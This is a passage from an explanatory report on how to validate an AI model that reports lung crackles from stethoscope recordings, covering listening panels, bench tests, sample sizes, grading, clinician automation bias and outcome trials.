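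A majority vote of three such listeners would be right about 98% of the time in the first case and 87% in the second. Real panels gain less, because listeners tend to make the same mistakes about faint sounds. Spectrograms can also help. In *The use of spectrograms improves the classification of wheezes and crackles*, 23 students' agreement with experts about crackles rose from a kappa of 0.38 with sound alone to 0.56 when they also saw a spectrogram.

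The panel also has to hear the recording that the model was given, because a second examination may sound different. Jácome, Aviles-Solis and colleagues (2018), in *Adventitious and Normal Lung Sounds in the General Population*, recorded 116 people twice on the same day, first breathing freely and then at a controlled rate of airflow. They heard crackles on breathing in from 19 people the first time and 18 the second, but only 5 people had them both times. A doctor's note that the lungs were clear therefore can't prove that the crackles a model reported were absent from its recording.

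Even the panel will be unable to interpret some recordings. In *Listening panel agreement and characteristics of lung sounds digitally recorded from children*, at least one of the two main listeners found the recording uninterpretable in 83 of 792 children with pneumonia. The researchers left those children out when they calculated agreement. Such recordings are worth keeping in a test of a free-text model, because they show whether the model still gives a diagnosis when experts can't interpret the sound.

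### Bench tests: silence, swaps, noise and rewording

The cheapest test is to give the model recordings with nothing on them. Wang and colleagues did this with StethoLM, which kept writing diagnoses. Suppose that a better model declines all 300 silent recordings in a test. Its true rate of invented findings could still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean answers in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$. The largest rate that would give such a clean result at least 5% of the time is

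$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. When no findings are invented, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of recordings, so a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 recordings. One invented finding among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes 300 separate tests. Running one silent file 300 times may test only one case, because many models give the same answer each time. The tester should collect silent recordings from different stethoscopes and rooms and pair them with different questions. Some recordings should come from a microphone that was covered, unplugged or not touching anyone. Even then, the 1% applies only to silent recordings of those kinds.

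Recordings of clear lungs are a harder and more important test than silent ones. If one recording in 200 is silent in practice and the model invents a finding in 1% of those, the error would affect at most one patient in 20,000. But most patients don't have crackles, so the model will constantly receive recordings of normal breathing. The tester could use 300 recordings in which every panel member heard clear lungs. If the model reported crackles in 9 of them, its false-positive rate would be 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 5.6%.

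To test whether the model infers fine crackles from heart failure, the tester needs recordings from people with heart failure but clear lungs. The tester swaps these into the patient's file and compares the model's answers with those for people of similar age who have clear lungs and no heart failure, recorded on the same equipment. If the model writes "fine crackles" more often for the people with heart failure, it is probably inferring the sound from the disease.

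The opposite test uses people whose crackles come from scarred lungs. The model should still report the crackles, but if it always adds "suggesting heart failure", it has only learned to attach that phrase to crackles. To check the stated location, the tester can replace the recording from the left lung base with one of clear breathing and see whether "both" changes to "right".

For the noise test, the tester adds speech, traffic or the scratch of a stethoscope on skin to a recording at increasing volumes. The model may keep its original finding or decline to answer, but it should not start reporting crackles in clear lungs. Scratching is the most useful noise because a short burst of it can resemble a crackle.

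Finally, the tester asks about each recording in several ways: "What can you hear?", "Are there crackles?", "Are these lungs clear?" and "Why does this patient have heart failure?" If the model answers yes to both the second and third questions, the tester can identify the contradiction without a panel. When nothing suggests heart failure, the model should correct the premise of the last question. The tester should report the share of recordings for which the claim about crackles changes with the wording.

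### Accuracy in consecutive patients at new practices

A model that passes the bench tests then needs external validation at new practices. Researchers should enrol every eligible breathless adult in order of arrival, so that the study includes patients whose diagnosis is unclear.

Suppose that the developer expects the model to detect 90% of heart failure and wants to estimate that sensitivity to within 5 percentage points either way. The number of patients with heart failure needed is

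$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.05^2} \approx 138.3$$

This rounds up to 139 patients. If 10% of the breathless adults have heart failure, the researchers have to enrol about 1,390 people. The number of cases will vary by chance, so they should keep enrolling until they have 139 cases.

Patients at the same practice tend to resemble each other, and they share a stethoscope and staff, so each additional patient there adds less information than a patient from a new practice. With 20 practices and about 7 heart failure patients at each, a modest correlation of 0.05 within practices would multiply the required number of patients by 1 + 6 × 0.05, or 1.3. The study would then need 181 people with heart failure and about 1,810 patients in all.

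The 90% target is ambitious. Crackles had a sensitivity of 64% in the studies that Arts and colleagues pooled, so a model that suggested heart failure only when it detected crackles would probably fall well short. Validating that model would also take a larger study, because a sensitivity near 50% is harder to estimate precisely than one near 100%. With an expected sensitivity of 64%, the same formula gives 355 people with heart failure, or about 3,550 patients in total.

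Reaching the target would not by itself make the sentence reliable. Among 1,390 patients, a model with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity would correctly flag 125 people with heart failure and wrongly flag 250 without it, so two out of three suggestions of heart failure would be wrong. That would be acceptable if the doctor followed up with a blood test, but not if the doctor prescribed a course of unnecessary medication.

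Small studies can't answer these questions, even if they enrol patients correctly. Bektaş Aksoy, Günaydın and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic*, enrolled consecutive patients at a Turkish hospital and gave three general models each patient's clinical details and chest X-ray. ChatGPT-5.2 matched the reference diagnosis in 78 of 120 patients (65%). It correctly diagnosed all 4 patients with pneumonia, but with so few cases, its true detection rate could be as low as 40%. The researchers say they did not formally calculate how many patients they needed.

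Their reference diagnosis came from at least two of three specialists, who saw the same forms and X-rays as the models but didn't examine the patients. This allows a fair comparison between a model and specialists with the same information, but it can't reveal errors in that information. Validating the crackles sentence requires an echocardiogram for every patient, including those for whom the model reported nothing. If 1,390 scans are too many, the researchers could scan everyone with a raised blood test result and a random sample of the rest, then weight the results to account for those they didn't scan.

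If three people listened to two recordings from each of 1,390 patients, they would make 8,340 judgements, which at half a minute each would take only about 70 hours in total. Jácome and colleagues shortened this work by having a second group of listeners recheck only the recordings that the first listeners had marked as abnormal. That removes false reports of crackles but can't recover missed ones, so the panel should also recheck a random sample of the recordings it marked as clear.

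### Grading each claim and weighing the harm

Two clinicians mark each claim in the sentence separately as right, wrong or impossible to determine, using the reference standards for that patient. A third settles disagreements. If they judged the sentence as a whole, they might mark it right because the patient does have heart failure, even if her lungs were clear. They should grade a mixture of sentences from the model and from doctors, without knowing which is which.

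The graders need the reference results because well-written medical text can look better than it is. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics wrote a care plan for each patient, then revised it after feedback from a language model. Academic doctors who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans. But doctors who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment, and laboratory tests gave mixed results. Neither group of doctors knew which plans the model had influenced.

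Claims also differ in how much harm an error does. The researchers should fix a weight for each type of error before they see any results, ideally with advice from patients as well as doctors. Here is an example with made-up weights and two imaginary models:

| Error | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse crackles called fine | 1 | 80 | 10 |
| Crackles invented | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Heart failure missed | 10 | 10 | 30 |
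| Total errors | | 100 | 60 |
| Weighted total | | 210 | 370 |

Model B makes fewer errors, but its errors do more harm under these weights. Other weights might be reasonable, so the researchers should publish the counts and check whether the ranking stays the same under different weights. In this example, model B is worse whenever a missed case of heart failure counts more than twice as much as a confusion between fine and coarse.

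If the model gives a confidence with its sentence, the researchers can also use the graders' verdicts to check its calibration for each of the three claims.

### Whether a doctor's review makes the text safe

Developers often propose that a clinician review the text before anyone acts on it. This would work if clinicians rejected the wrong sentences and accepted the right ones, but randomised trials suggest that they do this much less reliably than these developers assume. None of the trials involved body sounds.

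The most direct test is in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after completing 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free recommendations, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted the model.

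The 14 points are an average over all six cases. If the correct recommendations helped both groups equally, the score on the three cases with errors must have been about 28 points lower. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

The pattern is similar in real clinics. Abaluck and colleagues trained health workers to treat the feedback as potentially flawed and adopt only what they agreed with. The workers also committed to a plan before they saw the feedback, a common suggestion for reducing over-reliance. They followed about a third of the recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

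*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used such a system. Clinicians left their notes unchanged after the advice in 62% of visits. But the model made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 visits, and in 67 of those the final notes included that recommendation.

In several trials, however, doctors and medical students did better with a language model than without one. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reported that doctors in Pakistan with access to a model scored 71.4% on written cases, compared with 42.6% for those using conventional resources. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reported that students with a model chose the right diagnosis 77.5% of the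 time, compared with 32.4% without one.

Access to a good model doesn't automatically improve doctors' scores. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a similar trial with 50 doctors. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

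These results are compatible, because advice can help when it is right and hurt when it is wrong. Let *m* be the share of cases in which the model is right, *g* the gain in a doctor's accuracy from right advice and *h* the loss from wrong advice. The average effect is

$$m\,g - (1-m)\,h$$

The text helps overall only if *m* is greater than *h*/(*g* + *h*). If right advice adds 10 points and wrong advice subtracts 25, the model must be right more than 71% of the time. The trials in which advice helped used written cases, on which language models do very well. StethoLM was right much less often, at least by its developers' measure, so the same doctors might well do worse with it than without it. Nobody has measured *g* or *h* for sentences about body sounds.

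A trial could randomly assign general practitioners to three groups that assess the same recorded patients. One group would see no text, one would see correct text, and one would see text with errors planted in some of the sentences. For instance, the text might report fine crackles for a patient whose lungs the whole panel found clear. The researchers would count how often the doctors wrote the crackles into their notes and how often they ordered a scan or prescribed treatment because of them. Because the patients are recorded, the planted errors would not harm anyone.

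The researchers should test the exact layout that the product will use. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that, in a radiology experiment, the format of the advice strongly affected how well doctors diagnosed. A plain answer raised accuracy by 5.0 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5 points, but neither gain was statistically significant.

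Crackles are also harder to review than a written case, which the doctor can reread. A doctor who listens again with an ordinary stethoscope may hear something different because the patient is breathing differently. The product should therefore let the doctor replay the part of the recording that is supposed to contain the crackles. The trial could randomise this feature too, and log how often doctors use it.

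### A trial of outcomes, then monitoring

Better decisions in an experiment may not make patients healthier, and a health benefit is hard to establish even in a large trial. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial so far of a language model's advice in ordinary primary care. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers, who have three years of medical training, at 16 Kenyan clinics, and included 9,691 patients over 12 weeks. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the model and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, which includes no effect.

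The notes did improve. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinician had used the model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study of an almost identical tool, covering 39,849 visits in the same network. *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds* (Muriuki, 2025) reports that clinicians using that tool also made 13% fewer treatment errors. But Abaluck and colleagues point out that reviewers in that study judged the quality of care from the records, which can't show what the clinician failed to notice or write down.

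The Kenyan trial also gives a reason for the small effect on patients. Experts examined 1,000 cases in which the model raised its most serious alert, and rated 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. But they judged the clinician's decision to follow or ignore the advice unjustified in 716 cases, at least 634 of which must have involved good advice. Clinician review therefore let some harmful advice through and blocked a lot of useful advice.

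A trial of the crackles sentence could randomise practices and compare emergency admissions for heart failure. Suppose 2% of breathless patients are normally admitted within six months and the text reduces this to 1.5%. The researchers would need about 10,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they recruited 100 patients per practice, even a correlation of 0.01 between the outcomes of patients in the same practice would roughly double the total to 43,000. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate of more than 100,000 patients for deaths and hospital admissions in Kenya, where both were rarer.

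The trial could be smaller if it measured a more common outcome, such as the share of patients with the correct diagnosis and treatment after a month. The researchers would still need to count the scans, blood tests and prescriptions given to people without heart failure, because a model could score well by recommending tests for everyone. They should also record whether each doctor opened the text, since low use made TRICORDER difficult to interpret. They would need careful records to detect mistakes like the one in the Kenyan trial, where a configuration error briefly gave the model to some clinicians who were meant to work without it.

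The developer has to keep the same version of the model throughout the trial, or the result will apply to a mixture of versions. After release, every new version should repeat the bench tests, and if it interprets sound differently, it should also go through a new accuracy study. A practice could have the listening panel check 100 random reports a month, half with crackles and half without. If the panel rejected more reports than a limit set in advance, the practice would switch off the text until someone had found the cause.

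### What the reporting guidelines add

Four sets of guidelines set out what researchers should publish about such studies. Each fits a different part of the plan.

| Guideline | Kind of study | What it adds for the crackles sentence |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM | Studies of language models in medicine | The model's version, the exact prompts, and who graded the text and how well they agreed |
| STARD-AI | Diagnostic accuracy | How patients entered the study, where the data came from, the reference standard, and results for different groups of patients |
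| DECIDE-AI | Early use in live clinics | Who the users were, how they responded to the text, and any malfunctions or harm |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials | How the software handled poor or missing recordings, how the text affected decisions, and an analysis of its errors |

DECIDE-AI covers the stage between the experiment on recorded patients and the large trial. In this stage, a handful of practices would use the text for a few weeks under close supervision, mainly to find practical problems such as doctors recording the same side of the chest twice. The developer can still change the product, as long as the report describes each change.

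The guidelines govern what researchers disclose, but following them doesn't make a weak study strong. Researchers could follow STARD-AI completely and still use one listener as the reference for crackles, although readers would be able to see that they had.

### When there is nobody to listen

One objection is that the plan is too slow for the places that need the text most. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, according to Agweyu and colleagues' trial report, compared with 3.9 in the wealthy countries of the OECD. A clinic there has no skilled listener to compare the model with. Abaluck and colleagues found substantial deficits in health workers' care plans before the model gave any feedback, so even a mediocre model might improve care, and each year of delay would leave patients worse off.

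The plan needn't take years. The bench tests could take a few weeks once the recordings exist. If 20 practices each enrolled one breathless patient every working day, they would reach 1,390 patients in 14 weeks. Confirming the diagnoses would take additional time. The Kenyan trial enrolled its 9,691 patients in less than three months, in clinics where most care comes from staff who aren't doctors.

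Invented findings are also more dangerous in these clinics because no one is there to check the recording by ear, and the evidence from Nigeria suggests that less-trained staff won't catch bad advice in other ways. The bench tests on silence and clear lungs therefore matter more for these clinics than for a specialist hospital.

A model for a clinic without doctors has to beat the care its patients receive now, which is a lower standard than matching a cardiologist. Where scans are scarce, the developer could do the accuracy study at a nearby hospital that has them, provided the hospital also enrols people with mild symptoms. Health authorities could then introduce the diagnostic text at a few clinics at a time, in random order. Every clinic would eventually get it, and those still waiting would serve as the comparison group.

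Clinics could also send recordings to remote listeners while the studies continue. This would help some patients immediately, and the listeners' answers would supply the reference standard for testing the model. However, remote listening requires an internet connection and people with time to listen, and *Digitally recorded and remotely classified lung auscultation compared with conventional stethoscope classifications* reports only fair-to-moderate agreement between remote listeners and staff at the bedside.
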